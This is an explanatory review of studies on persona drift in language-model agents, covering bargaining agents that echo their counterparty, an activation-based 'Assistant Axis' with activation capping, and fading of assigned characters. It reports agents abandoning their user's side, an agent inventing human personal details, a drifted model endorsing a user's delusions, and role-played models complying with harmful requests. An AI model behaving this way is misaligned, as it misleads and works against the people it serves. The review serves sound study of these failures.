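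The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. "Customer agent" sounds like "customer service agent", and the customer's instructions mention a commission and "flexibility in pricing", which would suit a seller better. The strictest version of the prompt removes much of this ambiguity by stating that the agent represents only the customer and isn't responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in about two-thirds or more of conversations under every version, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

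Shekkizhar and colleagues also had agents play a doctor and a patient, who have no competing interests and no price to settle. Most models echoed less than they did in the deals, and many didn't echo at all. The researchers suggest that the doctor's authority and greater knowledge keep the two roles distinct. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, echoing at a rate of 30%, compared with 11.5% in the deals. In one example from another model, the patient agent began to interpret its own blood-sugar readings as if it were the doctor.

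Most models showed more echoing between customer and seller than between doctor and patient, the opposite of what we would expect if opposed interests protected an agent's role. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the roles, the subject and the standard for judging a lapse all differed between the two settings. For example, a patient who discusses test results with a doctor may sound a little like a doctor without abandoning the patient's role.

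However, advice conversations aren't always less prone to echoing than bargaining. In Luo and Laban's experiment, simulated clients asked for help with matters such as money, legal trouble and relationships. When the agents were given an ordinary conversation history, human annotators found echoing in 9–82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. The rate was highest when GPT-4o-mini played both parts. The annotators found no echoing when the software relabelled the history so that each agent saw its own messages as its own and the other messages as its partner's.

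Giving each agent a separate history, with its own messages labelled as the assistant's, takes little effort and is apparently very effective in conversations with confusing labels. Such labels probably don't explain the bargaining results, because those agents already had separate histories. In code that Shekkizhar and colleagues published for a remedy that failed, each agent's own messages carry the assistant label. Their customer agents therefore lost their role even though the history showed which messages were theirs.

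### Making an agent state its role

The most successful remedy in the bargaining study was a form with two fields. Each time, the agent had to briefly describe its role in the first field, then write its message in the second. The software passed only the message to the partner. With this format, the rate of echoing fell to about 9%.

The improvement is probably smaller than a comparison with the overall average of 32.8% suggests. That average includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest rate, but Shekkizhar and colleagues tested the form only with GPT and Claude Sonnet models because the Gemini 2.5 models could not reliably combine it with tools. The fair comparison is with the same GPT and Sonnet models without the form.

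Some of the remaining 9% may also be false alarms. Luo and Laban used a different model judge, Qwen-Max, which flagged echoing in 3–24% of the relabelled conversations in which human annotators had found none. GPT-4o may be more accurate, but any judge that sometimes makes this mistake will still flag some conversations after a remedy has removed all echoing.

A second remedy backfired. Every few turns, the software added a reminder of the agent's identity to the end of the agent's last message in its history. One customer agent that already sounded like the hotel copied the reminder, including the heading, into its next message and continued to sound like the hotel. One would expect this copying if a model imitates its earlier replies, because the reminder appeared to be part of how the agent normally wrote.

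The two-field form also puts the role in the agent's output, but before the message and hidden from the partner. The model therefore starts each message just after writing that it is, say, a customer looking for a room. This may be why the form works better than a reminder attached to an old message, although the study didn't vary placement alone.

### How long a negotiation lasts

Agents can reach deals much faster than they did in the echoing study. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts. A seller and a buyer had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the goods was high or low. The main experiment tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, each against a copy of itself. The pairs reached a deal in 98.9% of cases, after an average of 2.98 rounds out of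 a possible ten.

The two parties in this game take turns making offers, one per round. Three rounds therefore take roughly four messages, including the acceptance. In the echoing study, the first lapse came much later, at turn 7.6 on average.

The negotiations were short partly because of the experimental design. The prompts included the costs, the resale price and how quickly each side's profit would shrink with delay. When Liang and Xu removed the penalty for delay, negotiations lasted 4.02 rounds, compared with 3.39 in the matching group with the penalty. The hotel agents had more to find out, including which rooms were free and what breakfast cost, and were prompted to be conversational.

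Other researchers also design their tests to end quickly. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) limits the number of turns and gives agents explicit commands for making a deal or quitting. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) scores negotiations partly on how quickly the parties converge. Tests like these will tend to find little drift even if bargaining does nothing to prevent it.

Liang and Xu also repeated the main experiment without free text, letting agents exchange only numbers and decisions. Agreement fell slightly, from 98.9% to 96.4%, the share of the possible joint profit that agents achieved fell from 95.4% to 92.8%, and negotiations took a little longer. If conversation pulled agents away from their goals, they should have done better without it. Over three rounds, conversation seems to have helped slightly more than it hurt, but this doesn't rule out harm in longer negotiations.

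The weaker models did make serious mistakes within those few rounds. In 19.2% of negotiations between the lowest-tier models, one party accepted a contract on which it could expect to lose money, despite an instruction to reject such contracts. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the flagship models. Most of the errors came from buyers who agreed to pay more than they could expect to earn. These mistakes work against the user's goal, but they look more like arithmetic errors than drift.

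The contrast is especially clear for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It accepted loss-making contracts in only 2.9% of these short negotiations (2.45 rounds on average), but as a customer in the longer deals it lost its role about two-thirds of the time. The tasks and measures differ, so length may not be the reason, but reliably avoiding losses in short negotiations evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its role in longer ones.

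Having a deal to reach could limit drift in two ways. It could end the conversation early, and there is good evidence that it often does. It could also keep the agent on its own side while the conversation lasts, though the echoing results give little support for that. The agents that failed were still discussing the right room or car in fluent language that suited a sale, but they no longer kept the buyer's role separate from the seller's.

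An agent that accepts the first offer has hardly any time to drift, but its user may get a poor deal. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market where customers' agents looked for restaurants and contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

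The benefit to customers also fell when an agent's search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that contacting unsuitable businesses fills the context with irrelevant material and brings in more bad early offers. Qwen3-14B, a small model, had more basic problems. In the seven runs the researchers read by hand, it sometimes stopped before paying, bought things indiscriminately, or criticised its own mistakes while continuing to make them.

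### Giving ground while staying in role

An agent can also serve its user badly while still sounding like a buyer or a seller. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having 13 models bargain over a price for up to ten rounds. The partner was a program that chose its offers by a fixed rule and used GPT-5.2 only to put them into words. Since the rule could not drift, any unusual result must have come from the tested model or from chance.

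All the models except GPT-4o-mini closed more than 93% of the possible deals. Their gains varied much more, from 52% to 69% of the gap between the buyer's limit and the seller's. Serious rule violations, such as an offer beyond the agent's own limit, occurred in at most about 2% of negotiations, and seven models had none. Recent models therefore seem good at keeping to a budget when the negotiation is short and each move has a fixed format.

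The models were less good at handling the partner's language. In some negotiations, the wording gave useful clues about how tough the partner would be, yet all 13 models gained less when these clues were present, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops, despite having the best overall result. Zhang and colleagues conclude that friendly wording led models to concede too much and that pressure made them brittle.

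The comparison mixes friendly and hostile messages, so it doesn't isolate the effect of friendliness. Tone clearly affects how an agent bargains, but friendliness is not the only tone that wins concessions. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), sellers made much steeper concessions to angry buyers than to happy ones, although the angry buyers almost never closed a deal.

Information from outside the conversation may partly protect an agent from losses caused by its partner's wording. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on 11 of the models, using Amazon products for which the agents could see a reference price. These losses shrank for all 11 models. The reference prices may explain this, but the new version also changed the range of prices and left much less room for a deal.

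In each round, the models had to estimate their partner's limit, urgency and bargaining style. Over ten rounds, every frontier model's estimates stayed about as inaccurate or became worse. Any worsening is a change over the conversation, but it concerns the model's picture of its partner, not its own role.

Most of the other weaknesses in this research appear early in the negotiation. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some small models, acting as sellers, revealed early on the lowest price they would accept, against their instructions. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) finds that models identify what the other side wants early on, but often make concessions without getting anything valuable in return. The opening offers then largely determine the final deal. This is consistent with early replies acting as precedents, but it could also be ordinary anchoring, in which the first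 number influences all later ones.

Some models also seem to generally favour one side. In Liang and Xu's study, the buyer took 91% of the joint profit when two copies of Qwen3-Max negotiated, but only 38% when two copies of GPT-5.2 did. If a seller is generous from its first offer, its generosity reflects how it usually bargains rather than drift. To find drift, researchers would need to compare the agent's concessions with those it would have made in the same position at the start of a conversation.

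*Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the effect of length. This benchmark gave nine models scripted conversations about second-hand goods. At each turn, the model had to choose what the buyer was trying to do from a list of 20 options. The F1 score combines the share of the model's choices that were right with the share of the buyer's intentions it found. The models' average score was 44% for two-turn tasks, 47% for three-turn tasks and 43% for tasks with four or more turns.

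There is no clear decline in these figures, and small differences between them mean little because each length was tested with different tasks. After three turns, precision fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, while the share of the buyer's intentions that the models found fell by 4.5. Wang and colleagues interpret this drop as mainly a loss of precision, with the models still finding about as many intentions, but their own results don't support that.

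The benchmark also reports a "failure rate", which counts answers that were not on the list of options and does not measure whether a seller lost its role. DeepSeek-V3 gave such answers more than half the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 7–9% of the time, while most of the other models had rates close to zero. Neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro did steadily worse as the conversations got longer. Because the conversations were scripted, the models could not be led astray by their own earlier replies as sellers.

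### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a much less controlled test. In December 2025, Claude agents used the company's Slack channels to buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees. The agents bargained in free-form text, with no set procedure and no human intervention. The employees then exchanged goods based on one version of the market, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

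One employee, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. When a seller asked $75 for an old folding bicycle, the agent complained about the holes in its boots, pointed out that the bicycle needed work and offered $55. They settled on $65. The agent stayed in character and kept arguing for the buyer. The published exchange shows that an odd persona and sensible bargaining can go together, but at only a few messages long, it doesn't show whether they would last.

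The employees were not good at noticing when they had a weaker agent. In two other versions of the market, Anthropic randomly gave some of them Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. Across all versions, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Yet the employees rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Weaker bargaining is not drift, but users might well also fail to notice if an agent stopped pushing for them halfway through a negotiation.

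Some of the language resembled the free conversations between copies of Claude. One agent was buying 19 ping-pong balls as a gift for itself and called them "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility", a phrase from the seller's advertisement. The selling agent replied that the sale felt "cosmically correct". In a free conversation, the two might have continued in this style for another twenty turns, but here they had a $3 sale to complete.

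A surprisingly long exchange went less well. One employee's agent offered a free day out with her dog and discussed it with another agent. During the discussion, one of the agents apologised for its slow reply and explained that it had been busy "moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a human who was chatting online. The agents still arranged the outing, and it went ahead, so the agent kept to its task despite inventing personal details. With no price to agree on, the conversation also had a less clear endpoint than the bicycle sale, but a single example can't show that this caused the drift.

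## Measurements inside the model: coding and writing compared with therapy and philosophy

The bargaining experiments measured drift from transcripts, so they could detect it only after it had affected what an agent wrote. Lu and colleagues instead measured drift from the default assistant persona in the model's activations, comparing practical conversations with more open-ended ones. Models mostly stayed near this persona while helping with code or prose, but moved away from it while discussing a user's emotional problems or the nature of AI.

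### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, ranging from consultants and tutors to ghosts and hive minds, and wrote five system prompts for each. In every role, each model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. A model judge removed answers that didn't express the role. For each remaining role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations at a middle layer over all tokens in the answers. This gave one vector per role, or two if the model sometimes adopted the role fully and sometimes kept describing itself as an AI.

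They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant's vector was 3% of the full range from the consultants' end. On the next nine components it was somewhere in the middle. Roles inside these models therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the default assistant.

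The Assistant Axis is a simpler quantity that points in roughly the same direction:

$$v = \bar{a} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i.$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average activation vector for the default assistant, and $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ are the vectors for the roles the model fully adopted. Lu and colleagues recommend this difference over the main component because the main component can represent something different in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, it didn't clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest.

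To place a reply on the axis, they average its activations into a vector $h$ and compute the projection $\langle h, v\rangle$, the dot product of $h$ with $v$ (scaled to length 1). The projection is higher when the model's internal state is more assistant-like and lower when it is closer to the average of the other roles. It doesn't measure anything else about the reply. Across ordinary chat replies, all the persona components together account for only 19–34% of the variation in activations, and the rest probably reflects content and grammar.

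Moving a model along the axis also changes its behaviour. When Qwen had a system prompt to act as a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a large language model. After Lu and colleagues pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose, much like that in the later stages of the free conversations between copies of Claude.

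### The four subjects

For the conversation experiment, Lu and colleagues had another model play a human user who wanted to talk about coding, writing, personal problems or the philosophy of AI. They wrote five characters for each subject and generated 20 topics for each character, which gave 100 conversations per subject. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user in a full set of 400 conversations, so each of the three models under test took part in 1,200. The model under test had no system prompt.

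Conversations lasted up to 15 turns. These are apparently rounds, since the analysis covers about 15,000 user messages per model, or 12.5 per conversation.

In coding and writing conversations, the average projection fell slightly but mostly stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI, the average projection ended much lower. This general pattern appeared in all three models, whichever model played the user.

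Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably when users asked for a particular creative voice. Llama drifted most in philosophy and less when users discussed personal problems. Qwen had consistently low projections in both kinds of conversation.

A projection can be low without any drift. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the main principal component instead of the axis, some therapy and philosophy conversations fell over time, while others were low from the start. Some writing conversations started low and moved back towards the assistant. If a projection is low from the first reply, the model has responded to the subject but hasn't changed over the conversation. The difference between subjects at turn 15 therefore overstates how much drift occurred.

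### What the latest message predicts

Lu and colleagues also tested how well a user's message predicts the model's position in its next reply. They fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps coefficients small so that it can handle many inputs, to embeddings of the messages. The latest message predicted the reply's position well, with an $R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77, but predicted the change from the model's previous reply poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.10. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

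The researchers then grouped the messages by content. High projections followed technical questions, how-to questions, and requests for bounded tasks or edits. One user, for instance, wanted a checklist to scan while testing software. Low projections followed messages that pressed the model to reflect on itself, asked what its experience was like, disclosed something painful, or requested writing in a specific voice.

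This suggests how a task could keep a model close to the default assistant. A request for a checklist calls for the kind of reply that the default assistant normally writes, so the model returns to that character whatever it wrote before. Each new request has this effect, but it doesn't last after the requests stop. If so, a conversation might drift soon after its task is complete, as the audits of Claude Opus 4 also suggested.

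The results also count against the idea that drift depends only on a conversation's length. If it did, a coding conversation would have drifted as far from the assistant by turn 15 as a conversation about personal problems. The wording of the latest message would also predict little about drift, except where it revealed how long the conversation had lasted.

However, the two $R^2$ values don't show that the latest message controls the model's position. Suppose that the position is the sum of a part set by the subject of the conversation, a part set by the latest message and random noise, with variances of 6, 1 and 3. The model has no memory of its earlier position. The message reveals everything except the noise, so the $R^2$ for position is

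$$\frac{6+1}{6+1+3} = 0.7.$$

The subject stays the same from one reply to the next, so it cancels out of the change. If the other two parts are independent from turn to turn, the change has a variance of $2(1+3) = 8$. The latest message explains 1 of the 8, so the $R^2$ for the change is 0.125.

These invented values are close to the real ones, so we would expect a low $R^2$ for the change even if the latest message mattered and earlier positions did not. But most of the predictive power in this example comes from the subject of the conversation. We can tell from a message about a painful memory that the whole conversation is about personal problems, which is enough to predict a low projection. The regression would therefore give a similar result if each conversation settled at its own level early on and later messages had little effect.

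A better test would change the type of message partway through a conversation. One of Lu and colleagues' case studies does this, although it began with the user trying to make the model misbehave. The user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the projection started far from the assistant's range. It fell when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After several explanations, it returned to the assistant's range. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions.

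This supports the idea that practical requests pull a model back. But the return took several messages, so the earlier replies must still have had some influence. Liscio and colleagues saw a faster response in Qwen3-14B, whose expressed values shifted as soon as the simulated user began writing its own messages. Both cases suggest that the user's messages strongly influence the model, but neither gives a general estimate of how quickly a model responds to them.

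### Harmful replies and activation capping

An angel and a demon are about equally far from the default assistant, so moving away from it isn't harmful in itself. To test whether distance predicts harm, Lu and colleagues gave each model one of the 275 roles and an innocent question, measured the projection of its answer, and then asked one of 440 harmful questions. Models whose first answer was further from the assistant gave harmful replies more often. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the projection accounts for about 15–27% of the variation in the rate of harmful replies. Much of the rest presumably depends on the role, and the demon gave more harmful replies than the angel. Harmful replies very rarely followed answers near the assistant end.

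This experiment used assigned roles and only two turns, so it doesn't show that gradual drift leads to harm. The evidence for that comes from a few longer conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they were awakening an AI. Qwen's replies were cautious at first, but later ones dismissed the worries of the user's family and included the line "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Qwen's projection had fallen by then and stayed low.

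Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent such replies with activation capping, which stops the projection from falling below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0).$$

If the threshold is 5 and the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds three units of $v$ and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The correction applies to every token, at several neighbouring layers at once.

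The best threshold was close to the default assistant's average projection. Many ordinary replies must fall slightly below that average, so capping probably alters them too, although it seems to do little damage. On 1,100 prompts that used a role to elicit harmful content, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues tested capping only on Qwen and Llama. They chose the settings using the same kinds of tests, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

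Capping also improved the longer conversations when Lu and colleagues replayed them. Qwen discussed AI consciousness in a more measured way and stopped endorsing the user's delusions. When users were isolated, the capped models suggested that they contact other people. However, the replays reused the original user messages, and real users might have responded differently to the better replies.

These results show that changing the model's position can change its behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. They don't show what caused the position to change in the first place.

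### What else differs between the conversations

In the four-subject experiment, the subject, the user's character, the amount of emotion and the type of reply requested all change together, so the experiment can't show which of them keeps the model near the assistant.

A stressed user is probably not enough to cause drift. One coding user was a Berkeley student who was anxious because an assignment wasn't working and a partner was relying on them, and one writing user was an editor with three hours until a printing deadline. However, the simulated users had instructions to mention feelings only when this would get them better help.

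Having something to produce doesn't seem to be enough to prevent drift either. Requests to make a text more concise and requests to make it rougher and more ironic both have a definite product. Yet asking for an edit tended to keep the projection high, while asking for a particular voice tended to lower it. Drift may depend on whether the default assistant would naturally write the reply, and many tasks call for replies it wouldn't.

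The projection may reflect the topic as well as the character. When Lu and colleagues built the axis, every role answered the same questions, so differences in topic largely cancelled out, but they don't in the conversations. A reply about consciousness might have a lower projection than one about Python even if the same character wrote both. A fall within one conversation is better evidence of a change in character than a difference between two topics, but the topic may also have changed during that conversation.

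The simulated users' instructions described their purpose as "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model, which could have led them to push harder than real users, especially in the philosophical conversations. They were also supposed to move to something related when a topic ran out, rather than say goodbye. The coding conversations therefore nearly always continued with another task, so they don't show what happens when the work is finished.

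A better experiment would vary the subject and the type of request separately. A distressed user could ask for a checklist for a difficult meeting, and a programmer could talk at length about what makes code beautiful. If drift depends on whether requests are bounded, the model should stay closer to the assistant persona with the distressed user than with the programmer.

### Personal questions after hours of coding

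Some evidence suggests that coding doesn't keep a model's character as steady as Lu and colleagues' results imply. Ding and colleagues collected 57 long working sessions with coding agents, most of them software projects. At several points in each session, they told a model to set the task aside and asked it questions such as what its favourite programming language was. A model judge scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like they were. For comparison, they also asked the model the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length.

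Qwen 3 32B scored lower after the real material in all 57 sessions, by 0.47 points on average. Llama 3.3 70B scored about the same after real coding (2.65) as after filler (2.62), though Ding and colleagues tested it on only one session. Lu and colleagues had also tested both models.

Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding requests, while Ding and colleagues measured replies to personal questions that interrupted the coding. This difference may explain why the result for Qwen seems to conflict with its stable projections during coding. A long session could change how a model talks about itself without visibly changing its replies to coding requests. In that case, the task would partly hide drift instead of preventing it. Factual questions did not reveal drift either. When Ding and colleagues asked 22 models questions such as what 7 times 8 is, the scores after real coding and after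 filler were the same for 21 of them.

The shift in Ding and colleagues' study is also mild. A model loses points for naming Python as its favourite language instead of saying it has no preferences, but that answer would harm few users. The size of the effect also depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average difference ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges, so they disagreed even about its direction. The sessions came from Claude Code and Codex, so Qwen was continuing another model's work, which may have made it behave more like that model.

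Ding and colleagues found that the difference was already there at the earliest point they measured in each session and declined slightly afterwards. Lu and colleagues also found no steady build-up.

They also tried to reverse the shift by steering activations along one axis, but this didn't restore the judge's score. A model's position on an axis doesn't always match how it sounds. Lu and colleagues' success with capping may depend on the models they used and the kind of behaviour they measured.

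Ding and colleagues added tests of newer models in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 1.20 points lower after real sessions than after filler, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.16 points lower, and GPT-6's score hardly differed. Lu and colleagues' three models are older and smaller, and they answered without a separate reasoning stage. Their results may therefore be a poor guide to how far a current model would drift, even if the same kinds of message affect it.

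### The same models in bargaining and other conversations

Neither of these studies included bargaining. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. It tested Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash in price negotiations, emotional support, persuading someone to donate to charity, and other social situations. But every conversation had a goal, and the study measured success instead of drift. It also used a different scale in each setting, so its results can't show whether the models kept to their roles better when bargaining than when offering support.

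The experiment tested whether it matters how the partner's words reach the model. Normally, they arrive as user messages. In the alternative format, the model speaks by calling a tool, and the partner's reply comes back as the tool's result, as a hotel price would from a database. In this format, the model also keeps its private reasoning from earlier turns.

In the bargaining task, the model tried to buy goods from Craigslist listings. Chen and colleagues scored each deal by the buyer's margin,

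$$\frac{m - p}{m - t_b},$$

where $p$ is the agreed price, $t_b$ is the price the buyer hopes to pay, and $m$ is halfway between that price and the seller's target. A deal at the halfway point scores 0, and a deal at the buyer's target scores 1. A negotiation without a deal also scores 0.

The tool format raised Qwen's average margin from 0.51 to 0.73 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.51. If the buyer hoped to pay $60 and the seller wanted $100, Qwen's margins would mean prices of about $70 and $65. Keeping the earlier reasoning in an ordinary conversation raised Qwen's margin only to 0.57, so most of the improvement must have come from the rest of the format.

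The tool format may weaken the trained tendency to help whoever is writing, because it turns the seller's words into only information for the buyer to use. The results for emotional support suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because the format also helped when the model's goal was to help the person it was talking to. It raised the average preference score from 1.69 to 1.90 for Qwen and from 1.72 to 1.92 for DeepSeek, on a scale from 0 to 4. The format may simply lead these models to plan more carefully.

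The tool format also doesn't seem to have made the buyers hold their position better. On average across both models, buyers using it opened with offers that were lower by 3.7% of the listing price, but they then raised their offers by 1.8 percentage points more than in ordinary conversation. The agreed price was still about 2 points lower because the buyers started lower, not because they drifted less.

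The format did change how conversations ended. In the social situations, Qwen left 52% of conversations in the ordinary format with reasoning and 78% in the tool format, while the share that reached the turn limit fell from 24% to 3%. A comparison of bargaining with free chat would need to use the same message format in both, because the format alone can change how long a conversation lasts.

It is hard to predict where a bargaining agent would fall on the Assistant Axis. A message offering a room at a specific price resembles the practical requests that keep projections high. But the system prompt also has the agent speak as a buyer, and requests for a particular voice tend to lower projections.

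A high projection might not be a good sign. In the hotel negotiations, customer agents failed by sounding like helpful clerks, so their projections may well have risen as they lost their role. If so, capping could worsen the problem by pulling a buyer towards the assistant's usual helpfulness. Similarly, in experiments with assigned characters, practical tasks can draw a model out of its character and back to its default.

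The Assistant Axis would therefore need a companion measure for bargaining. An experimenter could use Lu and colleagues' method to build one vector for a buyer and another for a seller, and track where a customer agent lies between them. Running the same models in open-ended chat for the same number of turns would show whether bargaining changes the rate of drift, its direction or both.

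## Experiments with assigned characters, where tasks can speed up drift

Practical requests kept Lu and colleagues' models close to the default assistant, but they seem to speed up drift in a model assigned another character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had models play fictional characters through dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The characters faded when the user interviewed them, and faded faster when the user asked for things like recipes and travel plans.

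### Cutting a dialogue at ten points

The experiment used two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of these seven models played eight characters, including the vampire Lestat, the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000. The system prompt instructed the model to draw on the character's experience, beliefs and vocabulary, and not to reveal that it was an AI even if the user asked.

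In the interviews, the user asked about a hundred questions written by GPT-4o, such as where the character grew up or how it handles stress at work. In the other dialogues, the user's messages were ordinary requests from PRISM, a collection of real conversations between people and language models. The researchers fixed all the messages in advance, so the user never reacted to anything the model wrote. They ran each dialogue twice, with the messages in a different order each time, and ran every version without a character as a baseline.

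They then cut each finished dialogue at ten points. In a dialogue of 102 rounds, the cuts came after 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102 rounds. At each cut, the model received the system prompt, the dialogue so far and one test question. It answered each question separately, without seeing its answers to the others. The questions were the same at every cut, so any trend in the answers must come from the dialogue before them.

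Using one dialogue for a whole set of test questions saves a lot of computing, but it leaves each model with only 16 dialogues of each kind with a character (eight characters in two orders). An odd reply in round 20 stays in the history at every later cut and could affect hundreds of answers.

### What changed and what did not

A model judge scored the replies in the dialogues from 1 to 5 for knowledge of the character's background, style, and staying in character. All three scores fell in both kinds of dialogue, and they fell more when the user asked for tasks. The longest dialogues were 60,000 to 110,000 tokens long, well within every model's context window, so the system prompt was always in the input. The difference between the two kinds of dialogue remained after Luz de Araujo and colleagues controlled for the number of tokens.

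These scores compare replies to different requests. Lestat can say much more about being a vampire when asked about his childhood than when asked for a shortbread recipe. That could explain a lower score from the start, but it doesn't easily explain a steeper fall, because the requests came in shuffled order.

The test questions allow a fairer comparison because they were the same after interviews and after tasks. The table shows how the results changed as the dialogues grew longer.

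| Measure | After interviews | After tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | moved away from the character, towards the baseline | the same, but more strongly |
| Questions about the character | answers got worse | answers got worse, with no significant difference from interviews |
| General instructions | answers improved towards the baseline | answers improved, then got worse |
| Instructions with exact constraints | no clear trend | accuracy declined |
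| Refusals of harmful requests | rose towards the baseline | rose towards the baseline |
| Refusals of harmless requests | rose | did not rise |

In the first two rows, tasks did more damage to the personality the model displayed, but no more to its answers about the character's background or expertise. Perhaps a direct question about Lestat's past prompts the model to return to the role, which would hide some of the extra damage. The finding that drift is faster with tasks therefore applies more to manner and personality than to the model's overall performance in the role.

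Larger models drifted less from their assigned characters, but even the largest drifted a significant amount, and still did so faster when given tasks. The judge was reasonably reliable. One of the researchers rated 250 replies by hand, and agreement with the judge was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### A return to the default assistant

As the characters faded in these dialogues, the models mostly returned to their ordinary behaviour. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a program that finds combinations of words that distinguish one set of texts from another. For Gemini 2.5 Flash playing Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, "Magnificent" was one sign of the character and "As an AI" was a sign of the baseline. Over the course of the dialogues, signs of the characters became rarer and signs of the baseline became more common.

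After a hundred rounds, the program found 41% fewer patterns that separated the two sets of replies (95% confidence interval 36.5% to 45.7%). The average character had faded a good deal, but more than half of the distinguishing patterns remained.

The results for general instructions fit this account. Playing a character made the models worse at ordinary requests, such as converting a decimal number to binary. After long interviews, their answers were about as good as the baseline's, apparently because they were following the character less closely rather than getting better at doing both at once.

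The baseline's answers also got worse after long series of tasks, so the loss of a character can't fully explain the late decline. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the constant changes of subject distracted the models. The evidence on exact constraints, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions, is weaker because most changes from one cut to the next were not statistically significant.

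A return to the baseline only partly explains the changes in refusals. At the start, models with a character complied with more harmful requests than the baseline did and refused more harmless ones. If they were returning to the baseline, they would come to refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. Refusals of harmful requests did rise after both kinds of dialogue, but refusals of harmless requests also rose after interviews.

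Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first readily described how to stage a massacre for a television show, but refused after 102 rounds of interview. Other refusals were in character. When asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, replied that it was not "some Disney character's personal assistant". Counting refusals does not distinguish this joke from the assistant's own caution, so it is a poor measure of how well a model has stayed in character.

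The default assistant may also behave in more than one way. After 102 rounds as Lestat, Gemma 3 27B was asked what kind of drug crack is. It refused after the interview, saying it was "programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant", but after the tasks it explained what the drug is, how it works and why it is dangerous. Both responses sound like an assistant's, but a researcher who measured only refusals would score them as opposites.

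### Why the same request can prevent drift or cause it

Based on Lu and colleagues' finding, the technology news site The Decoder advises people writing prompts to ask for "a concrete output rather than an open-ended identity". This is sensible advice for somebody who wants the default assistant, but a long series of concrete requests seems likely to make a model drift out of an assigned character such as Lestat.

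The two findings are compatible if practical requests move a model towards the default assistant wherever it starts. In a simple illustration, the assistant is at 0 on a line, Lestat is at 10, and each request moves the model a tenth of the remaining distance to 0. After five requests, a model with no assigned role that had drifted to 2 would be at about 1.2, and a model playing Lestat would have moved from 10 to about 5.9. The requests affect both models in the same way, but they bring the first closer to its target of 0 and leave the second 4.1 away from its target of 10.

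Tasks may speed up the loss of a character, but the experiment with fictional characters doesn't quite establish this, because it had no neutral dialogues for comparison. The interviewer welcomed the character by name and kept asking about its life and opinions. Alternatively, characters may fade at much the same rate in any conversation, and these reminders may have slowed the fading in the interviews. A third set of dialogues, about the weather or the news, would help to separate the two explanations.

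It is also unclear whether the drift is caused by the requests or by the model's own plain replies, which later replies could imitate. An experimenter could test this by rewriting the early replies in Lestat's voice and leaving the requests unchanged. If the character then lasted as long as it does in interviews, the replies would be the more important cause.

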